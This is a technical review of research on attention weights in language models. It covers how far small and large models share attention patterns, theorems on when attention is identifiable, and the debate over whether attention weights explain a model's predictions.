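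Average similarity may also hide the few heads that matter most. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) disabled individual heads while models completed sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, and the model must name the person John gives a mango to. The test measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, "Mary", to "John". In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling a single head in the first layer reduced that preference by almost 90%. If a replacement gets that head wrong but the layer's other 27 heads right, the layer's average similarity will still be very high.

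*SmallKV* uses the small model's weights more cautiously. It sorts the tokens in the large model's cache into three groups, based on the small model's attention:

- The most important tokens keep their key and value vectors, and the large model computes their attention weights itself.
- Tokens in the middle keep only their value vectors, and the small model supplies their weights.
- The rest leave the cache.

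Borrowing the small model's attention weights is less risky for the middle group because those weights are small. If the small model's head gives a token a weight of 0.03 and the large model's head would have given it 0.02, the output changes by 1% of that token's value vector.

The method works well when memory is very tight. On questions about several documents, Qwen2-7B scored 40.8 with its full cache and 37.5 with 5% of it, when Qwen2-0.5B chose the tokens. H2O, a method that relies on the large model's own attention, scored 24.1 with 5%. It may seem odd that a model with a fourteenth of the parameters makes better choices than the large model itself. The reason is that the large model can no longer attend to tokens that have left its cache, so it can't notice when one of them becomes relevant again. The small model keeps its complete cache and can. (The comparison also favours *SmallKV*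 in another way: it moves tokens to slower memory and can bring them back, whereas H2O deletes them for good.)

### What the small model misses

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to how useful a small model's attention will be. In *SmallKV*, the four small Qwen2.5 models all have cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5-14B. But with 5% of the cache, replacing the 0.5B model with the 1.5B, 3B or 7B model raised performance on BBH by 30%, 64% and 84%, respectively. Some of this gain may not come from better attention, because these models have more heads to choose from than the 0.5B model.

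In *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how attention differs between small and large models. They used invented biographies that state a person's name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, in that order. To learn who works where, a model has to connect the employer with a name several sentences earlier. For 100 biographies, the researchers averaged the attention weights at the word just before the employer over all layers and heads, then ranked the tokens by average weight.

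All the models gave the most weight to nearby words such as "professional" and "role", followed by distracting details such as the birth date. The smaller models gave hardly any weight to the name, which is the clue that matters, and the larger models gave it only a little. The researchers then subtracted the small model's weights from the large model's, comparing Gemma 2 2B with 9B and Llama 3 8B with 70B. The name often had the largest difference, so the larger models were giving extra attention to the right clue, even though its total weight stayed small.

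Such a difference barely affects the cosine. Suppose two heads give these weights (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Sink | "role" | City | Name | "at" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Large model | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The large model gives the name five times as much attention weight as the small model does. The cosine similarity between their attention patterns is still 0.997, or 0.95 when the attention sink is excluded.

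Part of the extra weight on the name could come from its position near the start of each biography, where larger models have stronger attention sinks. Gao and colleagues left start tokens out of the ranking and put "Text:" in front of the biographies for Llama, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it. Birth dates also ranked high in the difference. The researchers attribute this to length, since a date has about seven tokens and a name has three or four.

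The difference was useful in training, though. Gao and colleagues made extra copies of the biographies with some tokens deleted, and trained the models on those copies as well as the originals. A token was less likely to disappear if it ranked high in the difference between the two models. For comparison, they also deleted tokens at random, or spared the tokens to which a single model gave the most attention. The table shows how often each model then named exactly the right employer:

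| Model | No deletion | Random deletion | Guided by attention | Guided by the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18% | 21% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63% | 51% | 44% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 24% | 21% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 71% | 61% | 96% |

Deletion guided by attention alone did worse than random deletion in three of the four models, and worse than no deletion in two of those. Deletion guided by the difference between models did best in every case. On real Wikipedia text, the ranking of the methods was similar but the gains were much smaller; Llama 3 70B, for example, went from 17.9% to 21.2%. The biographies may overstate how well the method works, because the important clue is always the name, and a rule that never deletes names might do as well.

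This is a problem for predicting a large model's behaviour from a small one, because the two models treat the obvious words similarly but differ on the subtle clues that make the large model better.

### Do different families have anything in common?

Comparing heads one by one may understate how much model families share, because models can spread the same work over different heads and layers. Attention rollout avoids this problem by following information through all the layers. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method to Abnar and Zuidema (2020).

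Rollout first averages the heads of layer i into one table of weights, Aᵢ. A layer also passes on each token's existing vector, which the identity matrix I represents, since every token then draws only on itself. For a model with N layers, the rollout is

(A_N + I) ⋯ (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

With two layers, this multiplies out to

I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

Each term is a route that information can take. It can skip attention in both layers (I), move between tokens in one layer (A₁ or A₂), or move in both (A₂A₁). If the attention weight from "sat" to "cat" is 0.5 in layer 2, and the weight from "cat" to "The" is 0.4 in layer 1, then information from "The" reaches "sat" through "cat" with a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

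The problem with rollout is that long routes far outweigh short ones. Qwen2-1.5B has 28 layers, so it has 28 routes with one attention step, 378 with two, and about 40 million with 14. On long routes, almost everything traces back to the first token, because that token can only attend to itself. If every step assigns 70% of the weight to the first token, 30% remains for other tokens after one step, 9% after two, and less than a ten-millionth after 14. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues found that a model's rollout looks much the same for every text.

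Order-Level Attention therefore groups the routes by number of attention steps and averages each group separately. The first order is the average of A₁ to A_N, the second order is the average of all products of two layers' attention matrices, and so on.

The researchers computed these tables for 12 models and treated them as pictures. Six of the models, from the Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, generate text from left to right. In one test, the researchers trained an image classifier on pictures from two families to recognize which of 1,000 texts each picture came from, then tested it on pictures from the third. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. In a second test, they took a picture from one model and searched for the most similar picture from another family.

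| | Classifier (movie reviews) | Image search (mixed texts) |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 80–97% | 83–96% |
| Second order | 65–93% | 74–94% |
| Third order | 57–89% | 57–90% |

Each figure is the share of texts that a method identified correctly, given as a range across models. The researchers also repeated the classifier test on their original texts after replacing the training models' parameters with random numbers or shuffling their layers. Accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 1.6%, which largely rules out the possibility that the classifier recognized texts from something trivial, such as where the tokenizer splits words.

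So models from different developers combine the words of a sentence in somewhat similar ways. But the tests are less demanding than the cosines above, because a picture only has to resemble its counterpart more than it resembles 999 others to identify a text. The researchers also zeroed any weight more than three standard deviations above the average of its row, to make the rest of the pattern visible. This removes sinks, but it could also remove a word that a model attends to very strongly.

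Much of what the families share appears to be grammar. A separate network given only the first-order tables identified which word each word depends on in over 60% of cases, for example that "cat" depends on "sat". When Liang and colleagues trained such a network on tables from Qwen2-1.5B, it got 65% right on that model's own tables, 46% on those of Qwen2-7B and 49% on those of Llama 3.2 3B. By this measure, Qwen2-1.5B was no more similar to Qwen2-7B than to a model from another developer. Shared grammatical patterns are also of limited help with a long prompt, where the task is to find which of many grammatical sentences contains the answer.

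### Does architecture matter more than size?

Maiorca and colleagues compared 2,211 pairs of models. They described each attention head with a single number, averaged over 170 documents, and sorted these numbers into ten groups by depth. The resulting profiles show how attention changes from the first layers to the last, but contain no information about particular tokens.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Average Spearman correlation |
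|---|---|---|
| One derives from the other | 17 | 0.99 |
| Family | 55 | 0.78 |
| Architecture, but not family | 108 | 0.82 |
| Neither | 2,031 | 0.37 |

When the researchers shuffled each model's heads, the correlation was 0. Architecture therefore seems to determine most of how attention develops with depth, and belonging to the same family adds nothing. For profiles that give one score per token, the two middle rows swap order, so a model from the same family is the better choice for predicting which tokens a large model attends to.

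Other studies compare what heads do instead of where they attend. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, disabled heads to find which ones a model needs to recite text from its training data. The important heads were distributed similarly across the layers in models of different sizes from the same family, with an average similarity of almost 0.9 among the Pythia models. The similarity was lower between families, and StarCoder, which was trained only on code, differed most from the others. Successive generations of OLMo resembled each other, which suggests that the developer's methods and data matter as well as the architecture. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) maps the heads that serve eight functions in reasoning, and its maps look alike for the two model sizes in each of the Llama, Qwen3 and Yi families.

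There is also evidence that models of different sizes have similar sets of attention patterns. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a network to fill in missing parts of the attention patterns of StarCoder2 models reading Java code. A network trained only on patterns from the 3B model had an error 9% higher on the 7B model than a network trained for the 7B model. On the 15B model, its error was 26% higher. This is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same text, because two models can have the same patterns but use them on different tokens.

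Venkatesh makes the strongest case for architecture. He compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own key and value vectors, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. He counted how many heads he had to disable before a model lost 80% of an ability. For repeating a pattern from earlier in the text, he had to disable two to six heads in the Qwen2.5 models, but 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. For choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, he had to disable one head in each Qwen2.5 model and two to five in the Pythia models.

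This shows that a larger model doesn't necessarily spread its work over more heads. It is less convincing as evidence that architecture matters more than size, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The head counts may not be comparable either, because disabling one set of vectors disrupts the seven heads that share it in Qwen2.5-7B, but only one head in Pythia.

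Within Qwen2.5, the location of the head that mattered most for choosing the name also varied with model size. It was in the last layer of the 0.5B model but in the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. Two models in a family can therefore do the same task with heads in very different places, so a head's location in a small model may not predict its location in a larger one. The study doesn't compare attention weights, so it doesn't show whether the models attend to the same tokens.

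### Why would models in a family agree?

*IAM* and *SmallKV* propose the same causes for the similarity: a common architecture, similar training data, distillation (training small models on the outputs of larger ones), and redundancy in the deeper layers of large models. The researchers call these explanations speculative, and their evidence supports some better than others.

Architecture and training data almost certainly both contribute to the similarity. The similarity that Liang and colleagues found disappears when the parameters are random, so models must acquire it in training, and most large language models learn from broadly similar text. The two causes are harder to separate because models in a family nearly always share both. Individual heads can still differ when models share both, as Bali and colleagues found on longer prompts with copies of one small model.

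Whether one model was made from the other may matter more. In *SmallKV*, the two Llama models scored 0.98, while the Qwen pairs on the same benchmark reached only 0.81 to 0.86. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the remainder using outputs from the 8B and 70B models (distillation). The small model thus inherited some of the large model's parameters, whereas in *bert2BERT* the large model inherited from the small one. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B in the same way, and it also stands out in the grammar test, where a network trained on its tables got 57% right on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Qwen2-7B. These few cases can't separate the effect of inherited parameters from that of distillation, but they suggest that results for Llama may not apply to families whose small models are trained from scratch.

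The evidence that deep layers are redundant is contradictory. If deep layers have simpler patterns that a small model can easily match, similarity should rise towards the end of the large model. *SmallKV* reports this for Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-7B. *IAM* finds the opposite for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B, with the closest matches in the first half. The two studies use different models and measures, either of which could explain the conflict. *IAM* can overwrite late layers with little harm, but that could be because few layers come after them.

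To separate these causes, researchers would have to train small and large models that differ in one respect at a time, such as their training data or whether they were distilled. None of the comparisons above does this.

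## Must models that produce the same output attend to the same tokens?

Models that produce the same output need not attend to the same tokens. Two attention heads can produce exactly the same output from the same text with very different attention weights. On long texts, almost any set of weights has infinitely many alternatives that give the same output. Some theorems suggest otherwise, but their assumptions don't hold when comparing a small language model with a large one. Whether two models that give similar answers also attend to similar tokens is therefore an empirical question about those models.

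### One output, many sets of weights

A head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors. Suppose a text has three tokens and the third value vector is the average of the other two, so v₃ = (v₁ + v₂)/2. Two heads with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then give the same output, although the first ignores the third token and the second attends only to it.

The softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, but the problem remains with positive weights:

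| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output | Output without token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50v₁ + 0.50v₂ | 0.17v₁ + 0.83v₂ |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50v₁ + 0.50v₂ | 0.44v₁ + 0.56v₂ |

To get the last column, I delete token 1 and scale up the remaining weights to sum to 1, as the softmax would. Head A's output changes far more than head B's. The two heads depend on different tokens, even though they produce the same output for the full text.

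Three long vectors will rarely line up this neatly, but Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that other weights giving the same output must exist once a text is long enough. A text of n tokens has n weights at each position. If value vectors have d entries, a given output imposes d equations on the weights, which must also satisfy one more equation because they sum to 1. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

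BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so for a text of 128 tokens, a head's attention weights can change in at least 63 independent directions while still summing to 1 and without changing the head's output. Llama 3.1 8B's value vectors have 128 entries, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens has at least 99,871 such directions. The rest of the model receives only the head's output, so the model's prediction stays the same too.

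The weights must also stay positive, which limits how far they can move. If a direction takes weight from a token that has only 0.001, the change must stop before that token's weight reaches zero. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its weights can therefore move only a little, except in directions that take weight from that token alone.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call what remains effective attention. In the three-token example, v₁ + v₂ − 2v₃ = 0, so changing the weights in proportion to (1, 1, −2) doesn't change the output. Removing that component from either head's weights leaves (0.33, 0.33, 0.33).

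Effective attention can also expose a sink. In the earlier example "The cat sat", the head gave "The" a weight of 0.67, although its value vector was very short. Its effective weight is only 0.01, compared with 0.28 for "cat" and 0.06 for "sat". (Effective weights don't have to sum to 1, and some can be negative.)

In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that ordinary and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer. The large weights on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared the two on five language tasks. On one task, the share of attention patterns in which most positions attend to the same few tokens fell from 27.9% with ordinary attention to 11.5% with effective attention. Separators and punctuation generally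 received less weight in effective attention, but BERT's special first token did not, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had suggested from a single example.

Effective attention is still a poor record of which tokens a head used. The head's output and the value vectors alone determine it, so two tokens with the same value vector always get the same effective weight, even if the head attended to only one of them. Heads A and B also have the same effective attention, although deleting token 1 affects them differently. Because every model has its own value vectors, two models that give the same answer can differ in effective attention.

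On short texts, effective attention doesn't help with sinks either. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that it equals ordinary attention on such texts, whereas multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed vector makes a difference at any text length.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raise a different objection, that the alternative weights must be ones a head's queries and keys can produce. For a text of 512 tokens, a BERT head has 262,144 attention weights, but its query and key vectors contain only 65,536 numbers. The head therefore cannot produce most possible tables of weights.

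This makes the weights more identifiable than the original proof suggests, but Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are still not generally unique. They propose shortening the key vectors, which rules out more alternatives, or making the value vectors as long as the token vectors. Their modified models did about as well as ordinary ones on ten text classification datasets.

### What if the outputs agree on every text?

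Heads A and B have the same output on one text but not on a shortened version of it. Agreement on all possible inputs is a much stronger condition. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves that such agreement generally determines the attention weights in a simplified network with one head per layer, no feed-forward parts, and no route for information to bypass a layer.

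The agreement has to be extremely precise, though. If the input vectors differ by a small amount ε, the first three layers affect the average output by amounts proportional to ε², ε⁶ and ε¹⁸. With ε = 0.1, these are 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸, ignoring constants. In one test, Konda estimated a single parameter of a two-layer network, assuming all the others were known. Noise of about 0.00000016 in the output was enough to make the typical error in the estimate larger than the parameter itself.

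*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) extends the analysis to several heads per layer and needs only a finite set of test inputs, but it requires access to the output of every layer. Neither result covers two language models that merely tend to give the same answers.

Training can lead to different attention patterns for the same task, as two examples described by Lopardo and colleagues show. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets and found that one layer's attention could be almost random while accuracy remained high. Cui and colleagues (2024) found two solutions to a counting task, one in which attention depends strongly on what the tokens are and another in which it hardly does.

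But training can also favour one of many possible solutions. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies a task that heads can solve by spreading their attention over overlapping sets of positions, but in the trained models each head consistently attended to its own small set. If large and small language models share such preferences, they could end up with similar attention even though nothing forces them to.

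### When close outputs do imply close attention

*Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* contains the most direct argument that a small model's attention should resemble a large one's. Its Theorem 2 compares two heads that read the same input vectors, and assumes that each head attends to at most k tokens. If their outputs are close, so are their attention weights:

‖a − â‖ ≤ 2cεL / (σ(1 − δ))

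- a and â are the two heads' attention weights at one position, and ‖a − â‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared differences.
- L is the length of the longest input vector, and the two outputs differ by at most ε times L.
- σ measures how much the large model's value matrix can shrink a vector. Every vector keeps at least σ times its length.
- c and δ come from a condition on the input vectors, the restricted isometry property.

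To state that condition, let X be the table of input vectors, one per row, and let u be any list of coefficients, one per token, of which at most 2k are not zero. Then

(1 − δ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖c·uX‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖u‖²

Here uX is the sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. The condition means that no combination of up to 2k input vectors comes close to cancelling. It excludes the opening counterexample by assumption, because the three vectors there cancel.

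The idea comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible if most entries are zero. In this case the attention weights are the signal and the head's output is the set of measurements. The proof has four steps:

1. If a text has only one token, both heads must give it a weight of 1. Any difference in their outputs then comes from their value matrices. The proof assumes that outputs are close on all such texts too, so the value matrices must be nearly equal.
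2. On the full text, the outputs differ by at most εL. Replacing one value matrix with the other adds at most another εL. The difference in attention weights therefore accounts for at most 2εL.
3. The value matrix leaves every vector with at least σ times its length. Before that matrix, the difference was therefore at most 2εL/σ.
4. Each head attends to at most k tokens, so their weights differ for at most 2k tokens. By the restricted isometry property, the combined vector can only be this short if the differences in weight are small.

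Suppose the outputs differ by at most 5% of L, σ is 1 and δ is 0.2. The property limits cL to √1.2, so the bound is about 0.14. That would be informative because two sets of attention weights can differ by up to √2, or about 1.41. If σ is 0.05 instead, the bound is 2.7, which is above that maximum and so rules out nothing.

### Does this apply to a small and a large language model?

The value matrix is the biggest obstacle to applying the theorem. In Llama 3.1 8B, each head's value matrix maps a vector of 4,096 numbers to one of 128, so it sends at least 3,968 independent directions to zero. σ is therefore 0, and the theorem gives no bound.

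Applying the restricted isometry property to the value vectors instead could repair the proof only for heads that attend to at most 64 tokens, even in a prompt of 100,000. This is because any 129 vectors with 128 entries are linearly dependent.

The condition on the input vectors is doubtful too. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* suggests that it may hold if the vectors' entries are roughly normally or uniformly distributed. But real texts repeat words. Llama models add information about position only to queries and keys, so if "Lyon" occurs twice as the same token, both occurrences have identical input vectors in the first layer. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, which violates the condition. A head could attend to either occurrence and produce the same output. In later layers the two vectors differ because they contain information from different contexts, but they may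 still be similar.

The theorem also requires both heads to receive the same input vectors. This is impossible for Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, even in the first layer, because the 70B model's vectors have twice as many entries. "Output" in the theorem means the output of one attention layer, not the model's answer, and two models can both answer "Lyon" after quite different computations.

Theorem 3 is a fallback that doesn't need the restricted isometry property. It requires outputs to be close on every possible input instead, and its bound grows exponentially with the size of the query and key matrices. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the bound can easily be more than 100 million times ε. So the strong correlation the researchers measured between draft and target scores supports their method much better than either theorem does.

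Their Theorem 1 is easier to apply, but it covers a different use of the small model, in which the small model writes a draft answer and the large model reads it and computes attention with its own queries and keys. If the vectors for the draft answer are within ε of those for the large model's own answer, the resulting token importance scores in a given head differ by at most ε times a constant. The theorem doesn't involve the small model's attention, so it only supports using the small model's text to predict what the large model will attend to.

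### Similar predictions and similar influence

Maiorca and colleagues have a theorem that starts from the models' predictions instead of the output of one layer. It concerns each token's influence, the same sensitivity to slight changes that they measured in Mamba and RWKV-4. Suppose two models make nearly the same predictions, and continue to do so when any one token's vector changes slightly. If both models also respond smoothly to such changes, each token must have a similar share of the total influence in both. (The theorem also assumes that predictions depend on the latest token and that the influence of earlier tokens fades with distance.)

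Smoothness matters because influence is a kind of slope, and two curves can be close together and still have very different slopes. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a curve moves it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Ruling out such rapid wiggles lets us infer similar slopes from similar values.

The theorem doesn't extend to attention weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a token's influence had an average correlation of 0.64 with the attention it received, weighted by vector length. Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge that the link between influence and attention is empirical. Their measurements also don't show that real models are smooth enough for the theorem's bound to apply.

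Their experiments fit the theory. In 26 pairs of models with a shared tokenizer, agreement on influence was higher when the models' predictions were more similar, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between the gap in predictions and the agreement. Agreement on attention also fell as the gap grew, but only among models with the same tokenizer. When the researchers pooled all the pairs, the gap didn't predict which ones had similar attention.

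They also followed Pythia-410M through training and compared its attention with that of four other small models. The correlation stayed near zero until Pythia predicted text better than a simple model that looks only at the previous token, then rose quickly and eventually reached 0.84. Most of the rise happened by step 8,000 of 143,000, while Pythia's predictions were still improving. This is only one training run, tested on 60 short passages, but it suggests that a model can learn to attend to the same tokens as other models long before its predictions are as good as they will get.

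## Do attention weights explain a model's own predictions?

Attention weights show only roughly which words a model's prediction depended on. The word with the highest weight usually matters more than a word picked at random, but other methods often rank words better, and researchers can train a model to give little attention weight to words it relies on. Most of this evidence dates from 2019 to 2021 and comes from small recurrent networks, not transformers.

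A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector after each word. The usual model in this dispute is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction. It produces a vector for each word that also contains information about the surrounding words. A single attention head gives each vector a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction, such as whether a movie review is positive. Excluding the input word vectors, such a network has roughly half a million parameters. It usually has only one set of attention weights per text, so there are no weights from different heads or layers to combine.

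### Attention against other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first test, they used Kendall's tau to compare attention with two other measures. One is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the output when they delete a word. The other is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The table gives the average tau, as a range where it differs between classes. In the last column, the network processes every word separately, without context.

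| Dataset | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from movie reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole movie reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
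| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.4 means that attention and the other measure agree only somewhat, putting about 70% of word pairs in the same order when chance would give 50%.

The last column suggests why. Without context, a word can affect the output only through its own vector, multiplied by its attention weight. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "waste" also contains information about the rest of the review, so a large weight on that vector isn't necessarily a large weight on the word "waste".

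Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's tau may hide agreement on the few words that matter, because it gives every rank the same importance. But noise from irrelevant words should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, and those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention on nearly every dataset, by more than 0.2 on average. However, neither gradients nor leave-one-out effects are a ground truth for what a network uses, so their low correlation with attention doesn't prove that attention is the inaccurate measure.

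### Changing the weights by hand

For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained networks. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word originally had a very large weight.

They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same. In classification, the predicted probability could change by at most 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that had almost nothing in common with the originals. In one negative movie review, the network put a lot of weight on "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The probability was still 0.01 when most of the weight was on "was" instead.

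The main exception was predictions for patients with diabetes. Their records contain a few words that are almost enough to identify the disease, and moving attention weight away from those words changed the prediction.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offer a good explanation of why the weights matter so little elsewhere. Let hᵢ be the vector at word i, αᵢ its attention weight, and w and b the parameters of the final layer. The weights sum to 1, so the score that determines the prediction is

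w · Σαᵢhᵢ + b = Σαᵢ(w · hᵢ + b)

The final score is a weighted average of the scores the network would give if it attended to each word alone. If three words have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, every possible set of attention weights gives a score between 1.9 and 2.1, and a probability of a positive review between 0.87 and 0.89. If instead "waste" has a score of −8 and all the other words have 0, reducing the weight on "waste" from 0.5 to 0.05 raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.40.

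The BiLSTMs were often closer to the first case. On AG News, where the task is to tell business news from world news, attending to a single word gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89 for texts the model classified correctly. The recurrent layers had already spread information about the class to most words, including words unrelated to the topic.

### Erasing the highest-weighted items

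Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which vectors matter to the final layer, whatever words those vectors came from. They set some weights to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted ratings for reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. Some networks attended to words and others to whole sentences.

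Erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and most exceptions were near ties. But the effect was often tiny. In the recurrent networks that attended to sentences, neither erasure changed the decision for 84 to 90% of the documents. Redundancy must be part of the reason, since a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough for the decision.

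They therefore erased items one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking at random and ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight.

In an invented example, a review has three sentences with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and scores of −0.2, 1.0 and −0.4. The weighted average is 0.12, so the review counts as positive. Erasing the first sentence, which has the highest weight, raises the average to 0.44, and the decision changes only when the second sentence is erased too. The gradient with respect to a sentence's weight is the sentence's score, so erasing sentences by gradient, highest first, starts with the second sentence. Erasing that sentence alone lowers the average to −0.26 and changes the decision.

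In every network with recurrent layers or convolutional layers (which combine each word only with its close neighbours), the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of these 16 networks, it needed fewer for more than half of the texts. The attention order usually beat the random order. But in recurrent networks that attended to words, the decision often changed only after a large share of the text was erased. Needing to erase that much makes for a poor explanation, whichever order is used. In networks without context, far fewer erasures were enough, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

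This test is somewhat unfair to attention. The gradient has a sign, so it shows which items support the decision, whereas an attention weight is never negative and can be large for an item that counts against the decision. Serrano and Smith recognize that attention might identify the items that influence the network in any direction. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't explain why the network chose one answer over another.

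### Could a network have learned the altered weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but reject their argument from altered weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace ignored those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text.

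Searching for attention weights separately for each review allowed too much freedom. A classifier's attention head applies the same scoring formula to every vector. If the vectors don't depend on context, "waste" always gets the same score, so if it gets more weight than "was" in one review, it gets more in every review that contains both. A separate search for each review can reverse that order in one and keep it in another, which no choice of parameters could do in such a model. A BiLSTM is more flexible because a word's vector varies with its context, but a single set of parameters must still produce the weights for all texts.

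There is also a difference in the opposite direction, because a network that has different weights from the start of training can adapt its other parameters to them, while a finished network can't. Two experiments that gave all words equal weights show how much this matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this from the start of training, and Tutek and Šnajder did it in networks that had already learned their own weights. The table shows the loss in F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

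| Dataset | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights after training |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6.9 | everything (F1 falls to 0) |
| Anaemia | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| IMDb | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| SST | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| AG News | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the networks in the two experiments differ slightly in size. But they clearly show that a trained network can depend heavily on its attention weights even though the same kind of network could have learned the task almost as well without them.

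Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets were useless for this debate, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of them, 20 Newsgroups, produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations. Excluding it slightly strengthens the case for attention, but the correlations on the other datasets remain modest.

### An adversary that learns its weights

A fairer test is to train a second network that makes the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter minimized

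difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

A larger λ rewards the second network more for attending to different words. With λ = 0, it only has to copy the original network's predictions. The table converts their results to 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher scores mean more similar attention. The adversary's score comes from the network with the highest F1 among those that differed substantially from the original.

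| Dataset | F1 of the original | F1 of the copy (λ = 0) | Similarity of attention | F1 of the adversary | Similarity of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 77.9 | 0.86 | 77.5 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia | 93.8 | 93.6 | 0.92 | 94.2 | 0.31 |
| SST | 83.1 | 81.6 | 0.89 | 82.3 | 0.26 |
| IMDb | 90.2 | 90.6 | 0.94 | 90.6 | 0.42 |

Networks can therefore have the same accuracy and nearly the same predictions but very different attention, which supports Jain and Wallace's main claim. But for the same difference in attention, the trained adversaries matched the predictions less closely than the separate searches did. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore say that the earlier experiment greatly exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate attention. The copies also show that networks don't end up with such different attention weights when training doesn't reward the difference.

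Tutek and Šnajder repeated this kind of experiment but drew few conclusions from it. An adversary that has to copy the first network's mistakes will probably learn similar patterns from the data, which limits how different its attention can be. Nobody can tell whether different weights are a bad explanation or another good one without knowing which words in the text matter.

### Passing the weights to a simpler network

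Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether learned attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and gave it a fixed set of weights for combining the words of each text. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
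| Learned by the simple network itself | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| BiLSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
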